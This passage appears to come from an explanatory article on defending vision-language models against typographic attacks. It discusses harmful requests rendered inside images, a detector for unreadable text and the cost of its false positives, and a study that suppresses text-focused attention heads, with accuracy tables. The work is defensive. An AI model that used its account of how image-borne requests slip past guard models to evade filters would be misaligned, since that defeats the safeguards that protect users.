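A filter could also detect that an image contains text it cannot read, as researchers proposed for spam in 2007. This would help when a guard would otherwise treat an unreadable image as safe. It would have made no difference in the test with Llama Guard 3, because the print was clear.

Unreadable text in an image is weaker evidence of bad intent for a chatbot than for a spam filter. People send chatbots photos of crumpled receipts, old letters and distant street signs because they want help reading them. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images are deliberately obscured, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 80 obscured images and about 5,000 ordinary ones.

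With numbers like these invented ones, blocking every flagged image would be a mistake. The system could run a second, slower OCR program on the flagged images or ask the user for a clearer photo. This follows Fumera and colleagues' suggestion to reserve computationally heavy checks for cases that lighter ones cannot settle. On a social media platform, where nobody has asked for help with reading, a human moderator could look at the image.

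A detector also has to recognize that an image contains text. Leading models sometimes failed to do this with images from a real moderation system. A filter that relies on the model to report unreadable words would miss the images where this happens.

### Changing the vision encoder

Some researchers change how the vision encoder handles text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop misleading words from changing how a model identifies objects. For example, a model might call a cat a goose because someone wrote "goose" on the photo.

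They placed words on ordinary photos and measured how strongly each attention head in the last fifth of the encoder responded to the area with the word:

text score = average response in the text area ÷ (average response in the text area + average response elsewhere)

A score near 1 means a head responds mainly to text. The researchers selected heads that scored well above the others in the same layer and reduced those heads' influence. The method required no training, and finding the heads took less than a minute per encoder.

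The method worked well on five CLIP models. Their average accuracy on one set of photos with misleading words rose from 55.1% to 71.7%. The gains were much smaller when the researchers applied the method to the encoders of seven VLMs:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% |

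A VLM passes the vectors from all parts of the image to its language model, so the words may still reach it through other attention heads. On images without misleading words, the intervention changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.6 points.

Liu and colleagues asked about objects in images where the words were distractions. When a harmful request is rendered as an image, the model needs to judge the words. Suppressing them doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse, and stronger suppression could prevent it from reading receipts and street signs. If suppression lowered the harmful compliance rate, it would most likely be because the model could no longer read the requests.
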